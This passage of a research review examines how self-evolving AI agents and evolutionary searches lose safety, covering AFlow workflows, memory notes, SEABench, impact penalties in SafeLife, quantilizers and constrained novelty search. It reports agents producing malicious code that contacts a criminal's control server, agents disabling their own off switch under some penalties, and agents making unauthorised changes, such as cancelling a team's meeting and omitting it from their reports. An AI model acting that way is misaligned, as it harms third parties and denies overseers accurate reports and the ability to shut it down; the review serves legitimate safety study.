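In the workflow experiment, a system called AFlow searched for a better way to organise a coding agent's work. It tried different workflows over 20 rounds, concentrating on the more promising ones, and the team kept the one that scored best on short programming problems. This workflow makes three independent attempts and then picks one. When the team asked for malicious code, the attack success rate was 54.4% with the original workflow and 83.1% with the new one. In one example, two attempts only pretended to contact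 a criminal's control server, while the third included code to actually contact it. The selection step chose the third because it matched the request most completely.

The refusal rate could have fallen without any single attempt becoming less safe. The original workflow refused 36.3% of requests. If three attempts refuse independently at that rate, all three refuse only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% the team observed. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so this can't be the full explanation. But a step that selects any answer over a refusal will reduce refusals even if the model is just as likely to refuse on each attempt as before.

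### Selection or fragile safety training

One explanation for these results is that selection for task success favours agents that comply more readily, much as selection for eggs favoured aggressive hens. Another is that safety training is fragile, and almost any further training weakens it. Qi and colleagues had earlier shown that even fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training.

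The evidence suggests that safe behaviour is fragile when models are retrained. Shao and colleagues collected the tasks that a coding model had solved correctly during Absolute-Zero training and used them for ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. The data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The original model responded safely to 70.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 63.5% after Absolute-Zero training and 52.25% after fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure might be a primary cause. But copying answers reduced safe responses more than twice as much as searching for rewarded ones, so the search itself doesn't seem to be necessary for the decline.

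Some selection remained, because the fine-tuning data included only correct solutions. A better test would compare a model fine-tuned on correct solutions with one fine-tuned on solutions chosen at random. Fragile safety training also can't fully explain the decline in two of the four Absolute-Zero models, because they started as base models, which haven't had most of the training that teaches a model to refuse.

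It also cannot explain the memory results, where nobody retrained the model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. The team let agents built on seven models collect notes only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With the notes, the agents carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks, whichever model they used. As a control, the team removed the notes and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents carried out.

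| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Safety therefore depends much more on the content of the notes than on their length. Agents became even less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time. Zhao and colleagues examined responses that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that most of the notes responsible described how to complete a task. Such notes contain instructions for acting but little guidance on when to stop.

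Part of the increase is less worrying because it came from agents that had previously failed at the harmful task through incompetence. In household tasks, notes that corrected the format of the agent's output caused between 18% and 39% of the changed responses, depending on the model. Counts of refusals, such as the fall from 159 to 87, don't have this problem, because bungled code doesn't count as a refusal.

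The length control shows that notes matter, but none of this evidence shows that selecting successful experiences makes memory more dangerous than keeping a random sample of harmless ones. The case that selection adds danger is strongest in the refund example, where the record lists success rates and the agent cites them. Researchers could test this by shuffling the success rates between actions and leaving everything else the same.

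### Evolution without a population

AFlow counts as an evolutionary search because it generates many workflows and the team keeps the best. The other systems mostly change a single agent that has no competitors. In Absolute-Zero, rewards reinforce some of one model's attempts over others. Memory systems store both successes and failures and retrieve the relevant ones. A new tool can stay in use because it worked the first time. These systems vary and preserve an agent's habits, so they resemble breeding less closely than AFlow does.

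A population would also help researchers find the cause of a decline. Breeders compare many hens to estimate how strongly egg output and aggression are correlated. Researchers could measure refusals for every workflow that AFlow tried and see whether those that scored higher on coding refused less. Shao and colleagues report refusals only for the first workflow and the winner, and two workflows are too few to estimate a correlation.

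Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built *SEABench* to compare each evolving agent with a copy that doesn't evolve. They criticise the earlier study for not tracing individual failures to particular changes in the agent. Their benchmark has 48 sequences, each with five learning tasks followed by five safety tests. All of them use the files of a fictional person, including email, health and financial records. The agents learn from ordinary feedback, and the team switches learning off before the safety tests. With three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), the evolving agents usually completed more of the later tasks than their copies, but failed safety tests that the copies passed. For example, one agent changed its standing instructions after feedback on an early task and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need.

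The benchmark shows that such failures occur but doesn't measure how common they are, because Das and colleagues searched for them. They took tests that the copy had passed and revised each one up to five times to find a version that the evolving agent failed and the copy passed. This procedure could find a difference between two identical agents. If each fails at random 20% of the time, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% in one attempt and 58% in at least one of five. To guard against this, the team had Kimi K2.5, one of the language models under test, judge whether a specific self-made change had caused each failure.

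### Reports from deployed agents

Most evidence of drift outside the laboratory is second-hand. Sheth and colleagues cite several reports about OpenClaw, including the deleted inbox, but that deletion resulted from a lost instruction rather than anything the agent had learned.

Another report is a better example of misevolution. An OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues cite a post about agent permissions on the site CrewClaw as their source. They provide no log of the changes and don't say whether the drift caused any damage.

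They also write that users can install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without confirmation. For this they cite *MemRL*, a research paper whose full title describes reinforcement learning on an agent's memory and doesn't mention OpenClaw. Their remaining examples are less direct. Behaviour reportedly drifted on Moltbook, a large community of AI agents, but a community's behaviour can change because its membership changes. An audit reportedly found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's registry of add-ons, but security flaws can exist without any drift.

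### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for most of the routes. The last column shows how much of the lost safety each remedy recovered.

| Route and remedy | Before evolution | After evolution | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: extra safety training on 1,000 examples | 64.0% safe | 59.5% safe | 62.75% safe | 72% |
| Memory, malicious code: tell the agent its notes are only for reference | 99.4% refused | 54.4% refused | 66.9% refused | 28% |
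| Memory, 40 cases: the same kind of instruction | 0% unsafe | 71.8% unsafe | 51.4% unsafe | 28% |
| Workflow: tell the selection step to avoid unsafe answers | 36.3% refused | 5.6% refused | 13.1% refused | 24% |

Extra safety training recovered the most, but from a small loss, and it required outside data, more computing and human supervision. The memory instruction did not measurably reduce performance in one test. The coding agent solved 60% of 50 repair problems both with and without the instruction, although a test of this size could miss a small effect. The workflow instruction works only after someone has found which step causes the problem.

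A warning helped more when agents were importing tools. Telling them to refuse unsafe projects raised refusals of the hidden malicious code from 7.28% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for another. Those two models still missed about three in ten malicious projects, and weaker models improved less. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that fixed instructions were not enough when agents were exposed to misleading memories, unreliable tool outputs and biased feedback.

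Zhao and colleagues let agents keep notes from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks. Notes about harmful tasks the agents had carried out made them less safe, while notes about refusals made them safer, even when the memory contained both kinds. However, agents with refusal notes also turned down harmless requests.

Das and colleagues monitored the written reasoning that agents produce before acting. They found that evolving agents reasoned about safety differently from their copies, and that a monitor could use this difference to prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Such a monitor depends on agents continuing to reveal in their reasoning what they are about to do.

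Shao and colleagues recommend scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again before each reuse, but they didn't test this. The second check matters because a tool that is safe for the job it was written for may be unsafe for another. The tool that removed names and phone numbers was suitable for ordinary customer records and became dangerous only when the agent applied it to medical data.

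## Penalties for changing the environment: the SafeLife experiments

Most remedies that researchers have tried on self-evolving agents target known dangers, such as malicious code hidden in a tool. An impact penalty is meant to work without a list of dangers. It lowers an agent's score for making its surroundings differ from a baseline, such as the state they would be in if the agent had done nothing. Researchers developed the main versions between 2018 and 2020 for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and tested some of them in a game called SafeLife.

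### A game with fragile patterns

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Some patterns stay still, while others oscillate or travel. A small disturbance can destroy a pattern or make it spread.

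SafeLife adds an agent to Conway's Game of Life. The agent can move around, push crates, and create or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it creates in a marked area, one point for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Many levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the score. These often lie among the cells the agent has to work on or across its shortest route, so it can damage them as a side effect. Some levels have spawners, which create yellow cells at random. Yellow patterns grow back after being disturbed, but many green ones don't. The program generates new levels automatically, so researchers can check that an agent hasn't just memorised one layout.

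SafeLife measures side effects by comparing two futures of the starting board, one with the agent and one without. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the board also changes by itself. If the agent finishes after t steps, the program runs the resulting board for another 1,000 steps and records the fraction of that time each cell is green. It then runs a copy of the starting board without the agent for t + 1,000 steps and records the same fractions over the last 1,000.

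The difference between the two records is an earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one arrangement of green cells into the other. Moving a cell n squares counts as tanh(n/5) units of work, or about 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. The damage score is the total divided by the amount of green on the board without an agent. It is 0 if the agent disturbed nothing and 1 if it destroyed every green cell, and it can exceed 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) gives an example in which an agent places a single cell beside a stable pattern and the pattern collapses. The score is 4/7 because the board loses four of its seven green cells.

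Wainwright and Eckersley say that researchers should use this score only for testing. An engineer could easily train an agent to spare green cells by penalising damage to them, but this would only show that the agent can learn an explicit rule. It is harder to find a penalty that treats all colours alike and still protects the green cells.

### Reachable states and attainable goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

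reward − λ · d(s; s′),

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and λ is the weight of the penalty.

One simple choice of d is how hard it would be to get from s back to s′. But any irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, takes account of every state the agent could have reached. Let R(s; x) be γᴺ if getting from s to x takes N steps, with γ equal to 1 or slightly less, and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

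d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose a room contains n vases, so there are 2ⁿ combinations of intact and broken ones, and let γ = 1. While all the vases are intact, an agent can reach every combination. After it breaks k vases, it can reach only the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations in which those k are broken, so the deviation is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The deviation is 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two. Each additional broken vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001.

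Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They argued that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has managed to write the correct one down. The designer picks N auxiliary goals, and the agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

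R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could later score on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. If each of n vases had its own auxiliary goal, worth 1 while that vase was intact, the penalty for breaking k vases would be λk/n, so breaking the tenth vase would add as much to the penalty as breaking the first. But writing a goal for each vase requires listing what the agent shouldn't break, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary, so researchers generate the auxiliary goals at random.

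AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which can matter for safety. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a small world where they could disable their own off switch. With an inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under some penalties that counted only losses, but not under penalties that counted any change. But an agent penalised for gains may also avoid making improvements that people want.

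### Three baselines for one vase

Krakovna and colleagues found that a badly chosen baseline can cause harm. In one of their test worlds, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent correctly rescues the vase and then leaves it alone. But this baseline causes problems when something in the world is supposed to change. In another test world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The starting state can't be restored once the sushi is eaten, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

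The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world the person eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase also breaks, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every step on which the vase differs from its baseline state. An agent that rescues the vase with 15 steps left and keeps it safe scores 50 − 15 = 35. If the agent instead puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks five steps after the rescue, the agent scores 50 − 5 = 45. Undoing a wanted change to escape the penalty is called offsetting.

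The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt. At the next step, the baseline is a world where the vase is already safe, so putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact, so comparing only the immediate results would miss the harm. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward with no further actions and compare what happens.

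| Baseline | Vase, after the agent collects its points | Sushi on its way to the diner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Left safe | Taken away (interference) |
| Inaction | Put back to break (offsetting) | Left alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Left safe | Left alone |

The agents in the table were penalised by relative reachability with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, offsetting disappears, because the agent can reverse the rescue and so incurs no penalty for it. The results are averages over 20 runs. The team chose the λ that gave the best true performance, but a designer who could measure true performance would have little need for an impact penalty.

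Stepwise inaction also has faults, because doing nothing isn't always safe. In Wainwright and Eckersley's example, an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* points out that an agent also has no incentive to undo a delayed harm it has set in motion. Once it has put a vase on the belt, doing nothing lets the vase break, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline.

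*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present, even if it does nothing. In SafeLife, cells next to the agent neither die nor come alive, so an agent that stands still can disrupt an oscillating pattern. The damage score avoids this problem by using a board with no agent on it.

### Results in SafeLife

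Wainwright and Eckersley tested a simple penalty that charged the agent λ for every cell that differed from the starting state, apart from the cells involved in its task. On levels without spawners it helped a little. When the task was to remove red cells, λ = 1 reduced green damage from 0.27 to 0.19, and the share of the task completed fell from 76% to 70%. The results were much worse on levels with spawners:

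| λ | Share of task completed | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Every new yellow cell counted as a change from the board's starting state, so the agents interfered on a large scale, destroying yellow cells to restore that state. At λ = 1.5 the agents did little damage because they did almost nothing. On another set of levels, where the only task was to reach the exit, λ = 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

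AUP did better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) had to find an auxiliary goal that an agent could learn in a world with billions of states. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the board into one number. The single auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares the results with those of an agent that had no penalty.

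| Task | Reward | Green damage |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% as much |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as much |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as much |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% as much |

The agent with the starting-state penalty did less damage than the AUP agent on two of the three tasks without spawners, though it earned less reward. With spawners, it usually earned no reward. AUP is therefore better mainly in worlds that change by themselves, which is also where most real agents would work. Each AUP trial took about 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the agent without a penalty.

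The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. When the team ran the same settings on new sets of levels for the first task, the damage was just over half that of the unpenalised agent, compared with 28% on the original levels. The team tested agents on their training levels, and damage tended to rise as the number of levels increased. Small changes in the settings also affected the results. Agents stopped moving when λ was well above 0.5. Using four or eight auxiliary goals didn't bring the improvement that earlier work in small worlds had suggested, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

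Burden and colleagues investigated whether agents trained without any penalty become safer as they get better at their task. They trained agents with two standard methods, DQN and PPO, and tested each agent on 13,000 levels that required it to create patterns.

| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 9.7% | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.23 |
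| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.24 |

The DQN agent's pass rate rose sevenfold with more training, but the damage it caused hardly changed. The damage PPO caused fell between 5 and 10 million steps and then levelled off. Burden and colleagues report the spread between levels but not between repeated training runs, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

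In the PPO results, damage was lowest when the agent earned almost no reward or nearly all of it, and highest in between. Burden and colleagues suggest that agents are most destructive when they only partly know what to do. If the same holds for evolved controllers, a search that stops early could select them when they do the most damage.

### Side effects of language-model agents

These experiments used small game-playing agents, but researchers have since applied the idea behind AUP to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. They penalise an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. Their system also adjusts λ as it runs. If the target is one harmful outcome in 20 actions, each harmful outcome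 raises λ by 0.95 of a step and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so λ settles only when harm occurs at the target rate. This removes the need to guess λ in advance, but someone still has to detect the harmful outcomes.

Other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) describes tests in which agents used email, calendar and ticket-tracking tools to carry out harmless requests. Each task listed the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as a side effect. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage caused a side effect if it also commented on a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal.

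Much of the 12.8% came from 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding Alice's email about a plan when two of her emails matched the description. Agents were instructed to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. The benchmark automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous task as met, which inflates the 12.8%. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

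DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the user's goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A search that selected agents only for meeting goals would score the two almost the same.

Listing what an agent may change avoids having to list everything it might damage. This is practical for a calendar, where software can record every change. It would be much harder for an office robot, which changes many things that nobody would think to authorise just by crossing a room. The list also does not measure how serious a change is, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

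Side effects can also affect other users of the same computer. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, a locked file or the only suitable meeting room. It tested 17 models on 268 such conflicts and checked afterwards whether the other task still worked. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other one failed. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book a room for eight people, and did not mention the cancellation in its report.

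The 44.5% rate shows that agents often resolve a conflict by disrupting other people's work when they have the power to. It doesn't measure how often they do this in ordinary use, because every test contained a conflict by design. Instructing agents not to affect existing tasks made the disruption less common but did not stop it.

### An impact penalty in a fitness function

Lehman suggested in 2019 that evolutionary search could adopt penalties for changing the environment. The SafeLife agents learned by reinforcement, so their results are only indirect evidence about how well this would work. In its simplest form, the search would score each candidate x by

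f(x) − λ d(W(x), W₀),

where W(x) is the world that the candidate leaves behind, W₀ is the same world after the same amount of time without the candidate, and d is the deviation between them. This is the penalised score f(x) − λH(x), with change standing in for harm.

This method requires extra simulation. If a trial lasts 1,000 steps and the search then simulates another 1,000 to catch delayed effects, each candidate needs 2,000 steps. If the simulator has no randomness and every candidate starts in the same world, the search can compute W₀ once and reuse it. But when every trial takes place in a new world, the search has to run W₀ each time, for a total of 4,000 steps per candidate. A stepwise baseline would need far more, because following a separate branch for 1,000 steps after each of 1,000 actions takes a million steps per candidate. AUP avoids most of this simulation by learning in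 advance how actions affect its auxiliary goals.

Comparing only the final worlds would allow offsetting again. A controller could rescue the vase, collect the points and then let the vase break, which would leave a world identical to W₀ and incur no penalty. If mutation produced such a controller even once, selection would favour it. The designer could leave the vase out of d, as Wainwright and Eckersley did with the cells involved in the agent's task. But a controller that kept the vase safe would then score the same as one that let it break after the rescue, so the fitness function would also have to reward keeping the vase safe.

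The penalty could also stall a search at the start. A controller that never moves has a deviation of zero, so it may have the highest score in early generations, when hardly any candidate can do the task. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar "inaction trap" in reinforcement learning, where training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually, from 0.001 to 0.1, to give their agent time to learn the task first. An evolutionary search could do the same over its generations.

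Selection would also exploit errors in d. If d tracks the position of objects but not their condition, a controller can scratch every wall in the office without being penalized. Chance also causes errors. In SafeLife, two runs of a level with spawners differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, even if no agent touches either run. A search that compares thousands of candidates would tend to pick some whose damage looked small by luck, just as the search for probes at Google DeepMind picked some designs with lucky training runs.

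### Optimising less hard

Lehman also suggested adapting the approach of looking for a good enough candidate instead of the best one, because side effects may often result from extreme optimisation. A quantilizer, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Jessica Taylor, does this by picking at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. In a search, the base distribution could be the programs that a language model writes from the task description alone.

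Let H be the harm a candidate does, with an average of h over the base distribution. The top fraction q can contain at most all of the harm in the distribution. Spreading that harm over a share q of the candidates gives

expected harm of the pick ≤ h/q.

If 1% of candidates are harmful and q = 0.1, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. It reaches that limit only if every harmful candidate is in the top tenth. Taking the best of 1,000 candidates corresponds to q = 0.001, so the bound is 10, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

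This safer method performs somewhat worse than choosing the best candidate. If fitness is normally distributed, a random pick from the top tenth averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 candidates averages about 3.2.

Unlike an impact penalty, the bound doesn't require anyone to measure the harm of the candidates being compared, but it depends on several assumptions. Harm can't be negative, because otherwise candidates with negative harm outside the top fraction could offset harmful ones inside it and keep the average low. The candidates must come from the base distribution, and someone must know that its average harm is low. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of candidates are harmful, an engineer would need to test about 300 at random and find no harm in any of them. The bound also applies to a single pick, so an engineer who deploys many picks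 has to add up their expected harm.

Evolutionary search violates the assumption about the base distribution because each generation starts from the survivors of the previous one. If variation adds no harm, the bound after g generations that each keep the top fraction q is h/qᵍ. With h = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one generation and 1 after two, at which point it is uninformative. If each generation keeps the top half instead, the bound first exceeds 1 in the seventh generation, when it reaches 1.28. Real variation can also produce kinds of harm that were absent from the original distribution, in which case the h/qᵍ bound doesn't hold.

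An engineer could keep the original bound by drawing all the candidates independently and selecting only once, but this gives up evolution's gradual improvement. The loss was small in most of Oved and colleagues' comparisons at equal token use. However, they compared the best programs from each method, so picking at random from the top tenth would lose more.

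## Constraints on searches for novelty

Novelty search rewards only difference, whereas impact penalties and quantilizers start from a score for doing a task. It therefore rewards a novel harmful behaviour as much as an equally novel harmless one. Researchers usually limit such a search with a constraint that forbids some candidates, however novel they are. They must also decide what the search should do with forbidden candidates, because this affects which permitted ones it can find.

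### What to do with a forbidden candidate

Suppose a walking robot has speed settings from 1 to 7, and its fitness equals its setting. Each mutation raises or lowers the setting by one. At settings 3 to 5, the robot's body sways and knocks over and breaks a vase in every trial, but at 6 and 7 it moves smoothly again. The constraint forbids breaking vases, and the search starts at setting 1.

| Setting | Fitness | Vases broken | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
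|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A search that discards every candidate that violates a constraint climbs to setting 2 and stays there. Setting 7 violates no constraints and is the fastest, but every line of descent to it passes through settings that the search discards. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015) warn in *Constrained novelty search* that discarding candidates this way can confine a search to a small, isolated group of permitted ones.

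A penalty of 0.5 per vase lets the search continue to faster settings, because each one still scores higher than the one before. A penalty of 2 makes setting 3 score less than setting 2, so a search that keeps only the best candidate gets stuck again. But with the lower penalty, if the search ends early, its best candidate may be a robot at setting 5 that breaks a vase in every trial.

Ranking places every permitted candidate above every forbidden one and sorts the forbidden ones by how badly they break the rule. This helps at the start of a search, when there may be no permitted candidates yet, because a robot that breaks one vase ranks above one that breaks five. Once there are enough permitted candidates to supply all the parents, ranking has the same effect as discarding the forbidden ones.

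The search can also evolve permitted and forbidden candidates as separate groups. A robot at setting 3 then competes only with other robots that break vases, so it can leave descendants at settings 4 and 5, and a descendant that reaches setting 6 moves to the permitted group. The forbidden group's progress depends on what the search rewards there. If setting 4 broke two vases, selection for fewer breakages would tend to push the group back to setting 3, while selection for novelty would push it towards setting 6.

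Some forbidden candidates, such as a game map with three bases where the rules allow two, can be repaired. But writing a repair procedure takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and Liapis and colleagues note that writing one is often as hard as solving the problem.

They also point out that the best permitted candidates are often very similar to forbidden ones, like an inexpensive machine part that only just meets its safety limit. This is a good reason to keep forbidden candidates as parents, since their offspring may be permitted. But it also means that a successful search tends to produce candidates with little margin for error, so if the measurement of harm is slightly off, some of them will actually exceed the limit.

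### Where a novelty score pushes

Novelty search scores candidate i by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and the archive:

ρ(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ d(i, μⱼ).

Here μⱼ is the j-th nearest neighbour, and d measures how differently two candidates behave. For robots in a maze, d could be the distance between their final positions.

Suppose seven robots stop 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres along a corridor, with vases beyond the 6-metre mark, and each robot's novelty score is its mean distance to its two nearest neighbours (k = 2). The robot at 3 metres has a neighbour 1 metre away on each side, so it scores 1. The robots at 0 and 6 metres have neighbours on only one side, so they score (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Novelty search therefore favours robots at the edge of the permitted area, whose offspring are the most likely to leave it. A new robot that stopped among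 the vases at 9 metres would score (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, more than twice any other robot's score.

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, proposed minimal-criteria novelty search to keep the search focused on useful behaviours. They modelled it on nature, where all successful organisms must survive and reproduce but do so in many different ways. A candidate that fails the criterion gets a novelty score of zero, which applies the discarding method to novelty. In one test, using mazes without outer walls, ordinary novelty search explored the space outside the maze, which took the robots away from the exit. The version with a criterion performed better because it ruled out this useless variety.

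Lehman and Stanley recognised that the method becomes a random search if no candidate meets the criterion at the start, because all candidates then score zero. To avoid this, they suggested putting a candidate known to pass into the first population.

Penalties are awkward to combine with a novelty score because each candidate's score depends on other candidates. If a forbidden robot at 7 metres stays in the population, the permitted robot at 6 metres has neighbours on both sides, and its novelty score falls from 1.5 to 1. Liapis and colleagues found it unclear whether a penalty should apply to the forbidden candidate's own score or to its effect on its neighbours' scores, which was one reason they separated forbidden candidates from permitted ones.

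### Playable maps for a strategy game

Liapis and colleagues compared the methods on maps made of square tiles, some of which block movement. A map counted as playable if open paths connected every player's base to all other bases and resources. They measured novelty by the share of tiles that differed between two maps. They used three map sizes, because playable maps are much rarer among large ones. Out of a million random maps, about 30,000 small ones, 852 medium ones and 10 large ones were playable.

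The team ran each method 50 times, evolving 100 maps for 100 generations in each run. Two of the methods kept playable and unplayable maps in separate groups. One of these rewarded unplayable maps for having fewer blocked paths, and the other rewarded them for novelty. The table shows results from runs in which most new maps combined parts of two parents. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps in the final population.

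| Maps | Method | Runs that found a playable map | Playable maps at the end, of 100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No constraint | 50 of 50 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Small | Discard | 50 of 50 | 96.7 | 0.40 |
| Small | Separate, fewer blocked paths | 50 of 50 | 51.6 | 0.47 |
| Small | Separate, novelty in both | 50 of 50 | 48.9 | 0.52 |
| Medium | No constraint | 50 of 50 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Medium | Discard | 43 of 50 | 94.7 | 0.30 |
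| Medium | Separate, fewer blocked paths | 50 of 50 | 50.1 | 0.42 |
| Medium | Separate, novelty in both | 50 of 50 | 47.5 | 0.48 |
| Large | No constraint | 34 of 50 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Large | Discard | 7 of 50 | 85.9 | 0.18 |
| Large | Separate, fewer blocked paths | 50 of 50 | 48.9 | 0.36 |
| Large | Separate, novelty in both | 30 of 50 | 44.1 | 0.29 |

Discarding unplayable maps produced the most playable maps but the least variety among them, except where the unconstrained search had hardly any playable maps to compare. On large maps, discarding usually found no playable maps. Its 7 successes are close to what chance would give. A run tests about 10,000 maps, and 10 in a million are playable, so about one run in ten should find one.

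The separate groups did better when playable maps were rare. Rewarding maps for having fewer blocked paths was the most reliable method on large maps and found its first playable map after 8.5 generations on average. Rewarding novelty among the unplayable maps took about 60 generations in the runs that succeeded. It succeeded in every run on medium maps and produced more variety there, probably because it reached playable maps in distant parts of the search space.

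These results with separate groups depended partly on an added rule that playable maps must produce at least half of all offspring. Without it, rewarding novelty in both groups left an average of only 3.5 playable medium maps. Splitting also works less well in small populations. With populations of 20, discarding unplayable maps often gave at least as much variety as keeping them in a separate group.

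How the search produced new maps mattered at least as much as the constraint method. When the team made each new map by changing 5–20% of the tiles in one parent, every method found a playable large map in all 50 runs. Discarding then reached a diversity of 0.54 on large maps, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for the separate groups. This suggests that the lack of variety in the first set of results came mostly from combining parents rather than from the constraint.

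Adding one hand-made playable map to the first population also helped. With parents combined as before, the diversity of large maps rose from 0.18 to 0.27 in the search that discarded unplayable maps, and from 0.29 to 0.43 in the one that rewarded novelty in both groups. The unconstrained search usually lost the hand-made map because its score did not reward playability.

An unplayable map harms nobody, so the team could test any number of them. In the last generation of the runs on small maps, about 3 of 100 candidates were unplayable with the discarding method and about 50 with the separate-groups method. If each forbidden trial did real damage, the separate-groups method, which produced more variety, would also do more harm.

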